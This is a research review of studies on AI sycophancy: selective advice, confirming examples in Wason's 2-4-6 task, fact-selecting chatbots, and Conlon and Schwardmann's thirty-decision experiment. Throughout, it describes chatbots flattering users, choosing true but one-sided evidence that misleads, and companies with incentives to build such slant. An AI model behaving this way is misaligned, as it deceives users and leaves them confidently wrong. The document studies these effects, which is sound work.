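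Other participants always saw the algorithm's estimate, never saw it, or saw it at random about a third of the time. For a last group, the researchers used the known outcomes to show the estimate only when it was in fact more accurate than the person's. The table gives the Brier score of people's final estimates (lower is better) and how often people who saw a different estimate adopted it exactly:

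| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Brier score | Adopted it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | – |
| At random | 0.245 | 68.3% |
| Always | 0.230 | 30.5% |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.219 | 73.5% |
| When it was in fact more accurate | 0.175 | 72.3% |

People did better with the selective program than with constant advice, even though they saw the algorithm's estimate only 37% of the time. Withholding advice at random did not help. Participants in that group followed the advice more often when they got it, but this did not make up for the advice they missed.

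Noti and Chen call this extra attention a scarcity effect. They have good evidence for it within the random group, where people who happened to get less advice followed it more. The large difference between the groups with selective advice and the group with constant advice is harder to interpret, because the selective programs also showed advice mainly when the person's own estimate was poor.

The improvement was modest. About a third of the defendants broke their terms, so someone who said 30% every time would have scored about 0.22, about the same as people with the selective program. The algorithm alone scored about 0.20. The selective program also changed the kinds of mistakes people made. If any estimate above 30% counts as a prediction that the defendant would break the terms, people with the selective program wrongly suspected 23% of the defendants who complied, compared with 38%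 under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who broke the terms, compared with 42% under constant advice.

Another drawback of constant advice was that people began to imitate the algorithm's estimates in their own first guesses. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, and these participants almost stopped doing so. People without advice guessed zero 10.5% of the time, and those guesses were more accurate than their other guesses. People who used the selective program kept guessing zero.

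A program like Noti and Chen's needs the person's own estimate first, and it gives no advice when that estimate is probably better than the algorithm's, however high the algorithm's confidence. This is close to what the rule above requires. A chatbot that says "I don't know" usually bases that only on its own uncertainty, and it may be talking to someone who has no first answer to fall back on. Neither experiment tested that case, or whether the chatbot's admission would lead such a person to decline to answer too.

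### More confidence without more accuracy

People can become overconfident with ordinary AI help too, not only in the extreme case where the advice is deliberately wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 27 people did visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their answer each time. The explanation was either a written argument from an LLM or a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

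| | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised their confidence slightly without improving their accuracy. That increase might also have come from seeing the puzzle a third time, because every participant got an explanation at that stage and the researchers had no comparison group without one.

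Explanations can be more useful when people can check them. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer were right on 48.5% of the questions, and those who also saw an LLM's explanation were right on 72.5%. The explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's right answers (89%, compared with 63%) and to find the right answer when the AI was wrong (48%, compared with 28%). A reader can follow a verbal argument step by step and notice where it fails, which is harder with a written account of a visual pattern. Even so, people who saw the explanation failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

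Confidence is most useful when it is higher for better work, because people can then use it to decide when to check again. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) examined whether AI advice weakens this link. In the first study, 200 people wrote plans for four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party, and could ask for a plan from GPT-4. They asked 81% of the time, and more than half of the resulting plans were very similar to the AI's.

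People who used the AI's detailed plans covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for people who worked alone. But the researchers had secretly removed one important step from each AI plan. Only 15% of the plans written with the AI's advice included that step, compared with 30% of the plans written without advice. People seem to have assumed that the AI's plan was complete.

Among people who took advice, those who had been more confident in their own planning wrote slightly less complete plans. The trend was reversed among people who declined advice, though it was too weak to distinguish from chance. The difference between the two trends was just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Colombatto and colleagues conclude that AI advice disrupts people's insight into their own performance, but the evidence is weak. People chose whether to take advice, so the two groups may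 have differed from the start, and an AI scored the plans.

The evidence that advice raises confidence is stronger. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

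## An AI that supplies evidence for the user's own guess

In the film experiments, an AI's false answers made people surer of themselves. An AI can also do this while telling people only true things, if it chooses ones that fit what they already believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026) study this form of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. They argue mathematically that it would mislead even a perfectly logical listener, and they tested the argument with a version of a number puzzle from 1960.

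### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, the students made up their own sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set followed it. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong rule and one never announced any. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos.

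A student who believes that the numbers go up in twos might try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and hear "yes" both times. Every set that goes up in twos also goes up, so such tests can't expose the mistake, but trying 2-4-7 would. For every set that fitted their current idea, students who were right first time had tried 1.79 that didn't, while those who were wrong had tried 0.24. The second group also announced a rule sooner, after an average of 3.7 sets instead of 8. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it in 16 of 31 cases.

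Testing examples that fit one's guess is often sensible, although psychologists often cite the habit as an example of confirmation bias. *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) shows when such tests are likely to reveal an error. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people, and a doctor's theory about who has it also picks out 10%. If the theory is partly wrong, it wrongly includes as many people as it wrongly leaves out. The people it wrongly includes are among the 10% it picks out, while those it misses are scattered among the other 90%. Examining someone who fits the theory is therefore nine times as likely to reveal a mistake as examining someone who doesn't.

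In Wason's puzzle, people can't discover their mistake by testing examples that fit the obvious guess, because all of those examples also fit the true rule. Klayman and Ha point out that such tests could reveal the mistake if the rule were "three even numbers", because someone who guessed "increasing by 2" might try 1-3-5 and get a "no". Batista and Griffiths used the rule "all even numbers", but had an AI, not the participant, supply the examples. An AI that offers only sets fitting both the guess and the rule will never offer 1-3-5, so the person loses the chance to discover the mistake from a "no".

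### Examples drawn from the truth and examples drawn from the guess

Batista and Griffiths's argument concerns a listener who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence:

p(*h* | *d*) = p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*) ÷ p(*d*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis and *d* is an example she sees. Her new belief in *h* is her old belief, p(*h*), multiplied by how likely *d* would be if *h* were true, and divided by how likely she thought *d* was overall.

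Suppose a listener is considering only two rules, "even numbers in steps of two" and "any even numbers", and gives each a 50% chance. The second rule is true. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that one in five sets drawn from "any even numbers" goes up in steps of two.

An unbiased source draws its examples from the true rule. Four times out of five, the listener sees something like 14-2-38, which rules out steps of two. One time in five, she sees something like 8-10-12, and her belief in steps of two rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. On average, her belief in the wrong rule falls from 50% to 17%. After three examples, only one listener in 125 would have seen no counterexample.

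A sycophantic source hears the listener's guess and then draws its example from that guess. Suppose many listeners think the two rules are equally likely, so half of them name each one. Those who name steps of two always see steps of two, and their belief in that rule rises to 83%. Of those who name "any even numbers", a fifth happen to see steps of two, and their belief in steps of two also rises to 83%. The rest see an irregular set, and their belief in steps of two drops to zero. In total, 60% of listeners end at 83% and 40% end at zero, so the average belief is still 50%. Every listener has become more certain, but as a group they are no closer to the truth. The result would be the same if the other rule were true, because the true rule doesn't affect which examples the source chooses.

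This holds for any number of hypotheses. If listeners name each guess *h*\* as often as they believe it, a sycophantic source produces each example with probability

p(*d*) = Σ p(*d* | *h*\*) × p(*h*\*), added up over all guesses *h*\*

This is the same p(*d*) that appears at the bottom of Bayes' rule. Averaging the new beliefs over all the examples the source might produce therefore cancels it out:

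Σ p(*h* | *d*) × p(*d*) = Σ p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*) = p(*h*), added up over all examples *d*

The average belief after the example equals the belief before it. An unbiased source instead draws examples from p(*d* | true rule), so the terms don't cancel and belief moves towards the truth.

An individual can still go badly wrong even when the average does not change. In the example with two rules, someone who guesses steps of two in every round would go from 50% confidence in that rule to 83% after one round, 96% after two, and over 99% after three.

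The average belief stays the same only if people name guesses in proportion to their beliefs. If everyone thinks the wrong rule, "steps of two", is 60% likely and names it, they all see examples that fit it, and their average belief in it rises to 88%. If they all favour the true rule and name it, the sycophantic source draws its examples from that rule and helps them. The harm therefore depends on people's initial beliefs, and those who start with a popular mistake could do worse than the formula suggests.

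The argument also assumes that the listener believes the examples come from the true rule. If she knew they came from her own guess, she should not change her mind, because each example would be equally likely whichever rule was true. Real users may fall somewhere between these two cases. In the model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), for instance, users correct for the slant they expect and are misled only by any slant beyond that.

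### Five kinds of AI and one hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people, who tried to find the rule behind 2-4-6 over three rounds. Participants said what they thought the rule was and how likely they were to be right, and an AI gave them more sets of numbers. The researchers compared five ways for the AI to behave:

| The AI's behaviour | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Gave random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
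| Tried to disconfirm the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Was agreeable | 11.8% |
| Tried to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Default GPT model, without special instructions | 5.9% |

People who saw random sets found the rule five times as often as people who used the default model. Random sets are very good at exposing guesses that wrongly require the numbers to increase, because three different numbers in random order go up from left to right only one time in six.

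Confidence moved in the opposite direction. Between the first and third rounds, people's rating of how likely they were to be right rose by 9.5 points with the confirming AI and by 5.4 with the default model. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming AI and by 56.8 with random sets. Most people in the random group still hadn't found the rule, so much of their new doubt was justified. Finding the rule doesn't explain the rise in the confirming group, because confidence rose by 10.5 points among those who didn't find it.

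An AI told to contradict people made them less sure of a wrong answer than a confirming AI did, but the two AIs did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule. One possible reason is that a counterexample can refute a guess and still reveal little about the truth. The set 2-4-8 rules out steps of two, but it still fits "increasing even numbers". Random sets vary in every respect that the rule allows, which makes it easier to see what they have in common.

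More people dropped out of the random group than out of any other, which may have inflated its success rate if those who left were struggling. Dropout probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if a third of the group had left and all of them would have failed, the success rate would have been about 20%, still more than three times the default model's.

Batista and Griffiths also report that the default model and the confirming AI had statistically equivalent effects, but their test was lenient. When comparing how often people found the rule, it treated any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as negligible, even though neither group's success rate was that high. The data are compatible with the default model being as much as eight points worse than the confirming AI, or about three points better. A safer conclusion is that the experiment found no difference between the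 two.

No group in the experiment worked without an AI, so the results show that the default model's examples were much less useful than random ones, but not that people would have done better alone. The puzzle was also abstract and low-stakes, and people may be harder to influence on questions where they already have strong opinions.

### Why an ordinary chatbot might choose confirming examples

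The default model had no instructions to flatter users. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have treated a request for help with a guess as a request to support that guess. Training on human ratings, which reward agreement, could have the same effect, and so could a general tendency to continue a text consistently with what the user has said. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

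Models may also favour confirming examples when they have no user to please. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the same task as Wason's students, finding hidden rules by proposing sets of their own. For every 100 sets that fitted its current guess, GPT-4o proposed only 25 that conflicted with it, almost the same ratio as the students who had announced a wrong rule. It found the rule in 11% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed 66 conflicting sets for every 100 that fitted, and found the rule in 73%.

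Instructions that psychologists had developed for people also helped the models. One was to take a property of the last set and build a new set with the opposite property. The other was to look for two rules at once, one for the sets that fit and one for the sets that don't. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, the two instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. These models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may search better. Jhaveri and colleagues studied models that were looking for a rule themselves rather than choosing examples for someone else, so their results offer only a possible explanation for the default model's behaviour.

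### True statements and representative evidence

An AI in this experiment could mislead people without making a false statement. It would be correct to say that 8-10-12 follows the rule, but a listener would be wrong to treat 8-10-12 as a typical example of the rule, because the AI chose it to match the listener's guess. The listener cannot tell from the example itself that it was chosen this way.

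An AI that supplies evidence for the user's own guess can mislead without saying anything false, which is a problem for any definition of candour as saying only true things. *Truth and Deception* (2026), an economic analysis, treats truthfulness and deception as separate properties. A statement is untruthful if it departs from what a shared language prescribes for the facts, and deceptive if it leads the listener to false beliefs. The law makes a similar distinction. A literal falsehood can be perjury even if it fools nobody, while consumer protection law recognises that a seller can mislead by omission or selective emphasis. Psychologists call the deliberate use of true statements to create a false impression paltering, and *JANUS* (2026) draws on their work to study how language models give a distorted picture while keeping to the facts.

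Paltering is deliberate, but a selection of facts can mislead without anyone intending it to. *RCMN* (2026), a study of public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context warrant. It lists intent among the things that affect how misleading a message is, but not as part of the definition. By this standard, facts chosen to fit a guess are misleading if they encourage someone to think that the guess has passed a test.

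Requiring an AI to say only true things still reduces the harm. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who starts out undecided between a true and a false claim, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round the user voices one of the two views, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot then draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the falsehood, and tells her one of them. An impartial chatbot picks the fact at random, while a "factual" sycophant picks whichever one better supports the view she just voiced but never makes anything up.

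When the user voices the false view, the factual sycophant has at least one true fact that supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so she hears a misleading fact in 64% of those rounds, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. Each fact multiplies her odds on the view it supports by 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it. With these numbers and enough rounds, her chance of reaching that point is about 15% with a chatbot that always selects facts in this way and under 1% with an impartial one. When Chandra and colleagues let the sycophant invent facts at will, half of the simulated users became convinced of the falsehood.

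Banning false statements would therefore prevent most of these errors but leave a substantial number. The factual sycophant does less damage because it sometimes has no fact that supports the user's mistake and has to report one against it. But selected facts are harder to notice than invented ones. When simulated users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, selected facts misled them more often than invented ones did.

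A stricter definition of candour would require an AI to choose evidence without regard to what the user believes, or to say how it chose. An AI that says "I picked these because they fit your guess" lets the user discount them, though Batista and Griffiths did not test such a disclosure. Choosing representative evidence is harder for most real questions than for number puzzles. It is easy to draw even numbers at random, but choosing representative facts about vaccines requires first deciding which studies count and how much weight each deserves. Sometimes a user wants supporting examples, for instance when writing one side of a debate.

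### Slanted questions about real topics

People can also cause the slant by the way they ask. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants, mostly on web searches. In one, people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term they would use to learn more. Their terms leaned slightly towards what they already believed (correlations between 0.13 and 0.24). In another study, people looked up a food or drink of their choice. Only 8% said they had worded their search to confirm a belief, and the pattern remained when the researchers excluded them, which suggests that people can ask slanted questions even when they are looking for information.

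Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, the groups' beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase they had searched. When the researchers showed everyone the same results under different search terms, beliefs did not differ, so the effect came from the results and not the wording of the phrase.

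They then repeated the test with answers from ChatGPT, which at the time used GPT-3.5. On gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, beliefs differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which way the question leaned. This happened even though the answers acknowledged the opposing view, so a sentence about the other side is not enough to make an answer representative. The studies measured beliefs, mostly on questions with no agreed answer, so they can't show whether people became less accurate.

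*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports an experiment in which short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The experiment separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, and found that the facts caused this change, while validation made people enjoy the conversation more. An AI with a neutral tone could therefore still make people overconfident if it kept selecting facts that supported their views.

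Leung and Urminsky found that prompting people to correct for their narrow searches had little effect. Changing the search engine or chatbot to return broader results, whatever the person had asked, led people to update their beliefs more. People took evidence against their view into account once they saw it, at least on topics such as caffeine and how thinking abilities change with age, where few people have a strong wish to be right.

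## Flattering AI advice tested across thirty decisions

A chatbot that favours what people already think might still improve their decisions on balance, because even slanted advice can contain facts and counterarguments they had not considered. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann measured the overall effect in an experiment with 1,510 people and 30 kinds of decision.

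### The tasks and the two chatbots

Each participant faced ten of the 30 tasks in random order. The tasks included splitting $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, sharing $3 with a stranger and estimating someone's tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from an earlier study by other economists, so they could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

After reading each task, participants said which way they were leaning. With $3 to share, for example, they chose between "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". They then either made the decision immediately or first chatted with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Everyone did three or four tasks in each of these three conditions. Both chatbots ran on either OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The only difference between them was that the more sycophantic one had an added instruction to help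 people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

Chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes. They began with a ready-made message that described the task and stated the participant's leaning, and 86% of participants sent this message unedited. The chatbot wrote about 160 words in total over four or five replies.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 arguments for and against the decisions, and another language model recorded which of them the chatbot raised. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the participant's leaning than one that opposed it; for the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference was 59 points. Arguments for the participant's leaning made up 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments and 77% of the more sycophantic one's. The language model's records seem reliable enough, since in a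 sample of 160 conversations it agreed with human raters on 79% of the arguments, while the human raters agreed with each other on 73%.

The ordinary chatbot tended to side with participants but could still raise objections. When one participant leaned towards committing to many paid counting jobs, it agreed that more jobs would pay more but warned repeatedly that they would become tedious. The participant settled on 10 of a possible 20. The more sycophantic chatbot told another participant, who leaned towards few jobs, that this was sensible and never mentioned the money they would give up.

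### What convergence measures

Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned in opposite directions on the same task. Decisions converge if a chat brings the two groups' averages closer together, and diverge if it moves them further apart. A chatbot that pushed everyone further in the direction they already favoured would make decisions diverge.

People's answers can converge while becoming less accurate. In the tax task, the correct answer was $10,500. Suppose that, on their own, people who lean towards a large tax bill would guess $14,000 and people who lean towards a small one would guess $9,000. If a chat leaves the first group at $14,000 and moves the second to $13,000, the gap shrinks from $5,000 to $1,000, but the average error rises from $2,500 to $3,000.

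The researchers classed only seven of the 30 tasks as having a correct answer. Many of the others depend on what a person wants. A generous person and a less generous one may have good reason to send a stranger different amounts, so a chatbot that leads them to send the same amount hasn't necessarily improved their decisions.

### Effects on decisions, accuracy and certainty

The tasks used dollars, percentages and other units, so Conlon and Schwardmann expressed every decision in standard deviations of the answers people gave without a chat. Without a chat, the two groups' decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both groups moved by about the same amount. The table shows the effects of each chatbot compared with no chat, in standard deviations:

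| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups' decisions | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gap between the groups' confidence that the higher option was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Average error on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty on tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty on other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The ordinary chatbot made people somewhat more accurate, despite its slant. When it was instructed to be sycophantic, it overall no longer brought people's decisions closer together, but it didn't drive them further apart either, so they ended up about where they would have been without any chat. With this instruction, GPT-4o still brought decisions slightly closer together, while GPT-5.2 did not.

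After talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, people became surer of whichever option they already leaned towards, so their views moved further apart. On tasks without a correct answer, they were also more certain of their decisions than after the ordinary chat. On tasks with a correct answer, they were no more accurate than with the ordinary chatbot and may have been less accurate. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, error fell by 0.12 with the ordinary chatbot and by 0.04 with the more sycophantic one. The 0.04 reduction could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two chatbots (p = 0.09).

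The ordinary chatbot's effect was fairly consistent, with estimates pointing towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Ten of these were at least marginally significant (p < 0.10), compared with one towards divergence, in a task about how much people would pay for coffee. If the chatbot had no effect on any task, one or two results in each direction would reach that threshold by chance.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. But some estimates by task type are imprecise. For moral tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from convergence of 0.21 to divergence of 0.07, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small divergence.

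The content of the chats seems to have mattered more than their tone. Decisions converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing arguments, stated more facts or, on tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number close to that answer. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's decisions better than how much the chatbot agreed with the person, and flattery was the weakest predictor. These are correlations, but they fit the earlier experiment in which one-sided facts, not validation, made people's attitudes more extreme.

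### What experts had expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic. But 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot to make decisions diverge, and only 10% expected convergence as large as the experiment found.

The experts were right that more sycophancy pushes people apart compared with less, but they wrongly expected this effect to outweigh everything else in the advice. Most of the few who predicted convergence thought sycophancy would backfire because obvious flattery would make people rethink their position. If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should have caused more convergence, but it caused less. Only 2.4% of the experts predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring people together and that added sycophancy would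 reduce this effect.

The survey may have exaggerated the experts' pessimism. They read a description of sycophancy and answered questions about it before answering questions about decisions, which probably made them think of the danger.

### Other possible explanations

Some of the convergence comes from the way the experiment measured decisions. Three tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. Someone who leans towards cooperating and then cooperates can't move further in that direction, so any change of mind brings the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about these choices instead of the choices themselves, the convergence fell from 0.22 to 0.14 standard deviations but was still statistically significant.

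A confusing chat could have a similar effect on the other tasks, because random changes to answers near the end of a scale mostly move them towards the middle. But most answers were not near the ends, and confusion would not explain why people made smaller errors.

The researchers also checked whether their instructions had made the chatbot unusually even-handed. They had told it that it was taking part in a research study and asked for replies of about two sentences. Removing either instruction changed the share of supporting arguments in its first replies by only about two percentage points. The task about carbon offsets had misleading labels, but leaving it out made the convergence slightly larger.

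It is harder to rule out that people simply benefited from more time to think. Those who chatted spent about three minutes on the task before deciding, while the others went straight to the decision. Conlon and Schwardmann found that longer chats did not cause more convergence. But every chat lasted at least two and a half minutes, so this comparison can't show the effect of the first few minutes of thinking. A better test would have included a group that thought about the task alone for three minutes.

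### Correcting for an expected slant

Conlon and Schwardmann propose a model to explain how slanted advice can still bring people's views closer together. In it, users expect some sycophancy and correct for it. Suppose an AI's honest answer is 50, but it adds 10 in the direction the user favours. A user who expects this hears 60, subtracts 10 and recovers the honest answer. If the slant rises to 20 without her noticing, she hears 70, still subtracts 10 and ends at 60.

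Now suppose two users would choose 70 and 30 on their own, and each gives the corrected advice half the weight in the final answer. Both expect a slant of 10:

| Actual slant | The users hear | After correction | Final answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 70 and 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 | 60 and 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 70 and 30 | 60 and 40 | 65 and 35 | 30 |
| 30 | 80 and 20 | 70 and 30 | 70 and 30 | 40 |

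In general, if *w* is the weight users give the advice,

change in gap = *w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

A slant that users expect has no effect on the gap between them, and they move further apart only if the unexpected part of the slant is more than half the original gap. This reproduces the main results. If the ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as people expected, its advice would bring them closer together. An unusually sycophantic chatbot would exceed their expectations and cancel this convergence.

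But convergence alone does not show that people correct for sycophancy. If the two users in the example expected no slant, a slant of 10 would leave them at 65 and 35, which is closer together than 70 and 30. People can take advice at face value and still converge, as long as the slant is small compared with their disagreement.

Sycophancy that users expect can also do harm in this model if it varies from answer to answer, because users can subtract only the average. If the slant never changes, a user can halve her error variance by averaging her estimate with the corrected advice of an equally accurate AI. If the slant varies as much as the AI's other errors do, the corrected advice still doesn't mislead her on average, but the best weight to give it falls from a half to a third, leaving two-thirds of her error variance.

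### Which users the model fits

The model should fit people who have used chatbots enough to know how much chatbots flatter, and Conlon and Schwardmann find some support for this. With the ordinary chatbot, decisions converged by 0.26 standard deviations among people who use AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among everyone else (p = 0.02). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that less frequent users underestimate sycophancy and so correct for it too little.

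Less frequent users may instead give AI advice less weight, whatever they think of its slant. They rated the chats as considerably less useful and reacted less to added sycophancy. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the added sycophancy moved their decisions apart by only about 0.06, versus 0.23 for frequent users. In the model, the effect of added slant depends on how much weight users give the advice, not on how much slant they expect, so a lower weight would explain both results. However, the estimates for less frequent users are imprecise.

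Some people notice sycophancy and adjust, but many don't. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes Reddit users who devised their own ways to detect and counter it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with chatbots that differed in sycophancy, and 12 of the 24 reported no difference between them. One participant who did notice said that agreement made them take the advice "with a grain of salt", which is the reaction assumed in the model.

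Knowing about sycophancy may not be enough to correct for it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a 2,800-person experiment in which people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw a label above the chat warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and some also read about the harm this can do. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot, but not how much it influenced them. Even users who believe such a warning may not know how much to discount the chatbot's advice.

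The right correction also depends on which AI is giving the advice. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) measured sycophancy on posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the user stated a view plainly and with moderate conviction, three Claude models scored about 0.2, while a Llama and a Mistral model scored above 0.6. Someone who had learned how much to discount a Claude model's agreement would discount agreement from the Llama or Mistral model too little.

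A slant is also easier to correct for when the advice is a number. When an AI leaves out arguments, a user may know that something is missing but not what it is. Chandra and colleagues simulated ideal users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to infer how often it was. These users became convinced of a falsehood much less often than users who suspected nothing, but more often than they would have with an impartial chatbot, especially when the chatbot was sycophantic only some of the time. With a chatbot that could invent facts, the risk fell when more than about 60% of its replies were sycophantic, because the users quickly recognised the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot.

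### Sycophancy on the market

Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether the chatbots people normally use are more sycophantic than the ones in the experiment, which would make its results less reassuring. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, and measured the share of supporting arguments in each model's first reply. Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic one. They found no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

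These comparisons cover only first replies to questions about economic decisions, and a model may become more sycophantic as a conversation continues. The current level of sycophancy may also be avoidable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model without special instructions agreed with users' stated views on a set of survey questions 71.7% of the time. An instruction to put accuracy before agreement reduced this to 54.8%, while a strongly sycophantic instruction raised it to 89.5%.

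Companies might make chatbots more flattering if users wanted that. After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants to rate the chatbot and say whether they wanted to use it again, and for 1% of participants one of these choices took effect. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though this difference could be due to chance. They showed a clearer preference for the newer model, and were about 5 percentage points more likely to want to use GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

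These results show no demand for extra sycophancy. They can't show whether people would prefer less, because the experiment had no chatbot that was less sycophantic than the ordinary one. Preferences may also depend on the subject. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that users preferred the sycophantic models for personal advice.

Before some decisions, participants could say whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one with the AI. They were more likely to want help with complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral ones. The ordinary chatbot caused about as much convergence on tasks where people wanted its help as on tasks where they didn't, so their choice of tasks did not suggest a hidden danger either.

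A company could have a reason to make its AI sycophantic even if users don't enjoy being agreed with. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its AI to look as reliable on a user's topic as it is on the tasks the company advertises. Suppose a user expects the answer to be 100 and the AI's evidence points to 200. A very reliable AI can rely on its evidence and might answer 190, while a less reliable one should be more cautious and answer 150. To look more reliable, the weaker AI would have to exaggerate by answering further from what the user expects, which is the opposite of sycophancy.

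The incentive can reverse if users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones. Checks tend to expose the weaker AI, because its answers are usually further from the truth. It can then look more reliable by giving answers close to what the user already believes, which users check less often. Cheng and Reshidi prove that the company's best policy is then sycophantic on at least some answers. The amount of slant depends on how reliable the AI is on the topic, so a user who learned to correct for it on tax questions could correct by the wrong amount on medical ones.

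### Why the number puzzle gave a different result

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, concluded from their number puzzle that ordinary chatbots suppress discovery, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. Both findings could be right, because the two experiments compared the AI with different things. Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no AI, while Batista and Griffiths compared it mainly with random examples. An ordinary chatbot could be better than no advice and worse than impartial advice.

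In the decision experiment, raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% reduced convergence by 0.18 standard deviations. If the same relationship held below 62%, an impartial chatbot that gave equal numbers of arguments on each side would cause convergence of roughly 0.36 standard deviations instead of 0.22. Nobody has tested such a chatbot on these tasks, and more convergence would not necessarily mean better decisions.

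The AIs also supplied different kinds of information. In the number puzzle, a set of numbers that fitted the person's guess gave no hint that the guess might be wrong. In the decision tasks, more than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the person's leaning. The chatbot could also explain a rule or do a calculation, which helps people whichever way they lean. For example, it told one participant deciding how much to pay into a group fund that each dollar they paid in would return 40 cents to them personally.

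Users may also have made different assumptions about the AI. In the puzzle, people had good reason to treat the AI's examples as a fair sample, since it was supposed to help them find the rule. Someone who asks a chatbot for its opinion on a decision has more reason to expect it to be agreeable. Neither experiment measured these assumptions, so this explanation is more speculative than the other two.

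Measuring convergence would also have failed to detect the most important error in the puzzle. If a chatbot convinced everyone that the numbers go up in twos, their answers would converge on the wrong rule. Only the seven tasks with a correct answer in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment could reveal such a shared mistake.

### Short chats and small stakes

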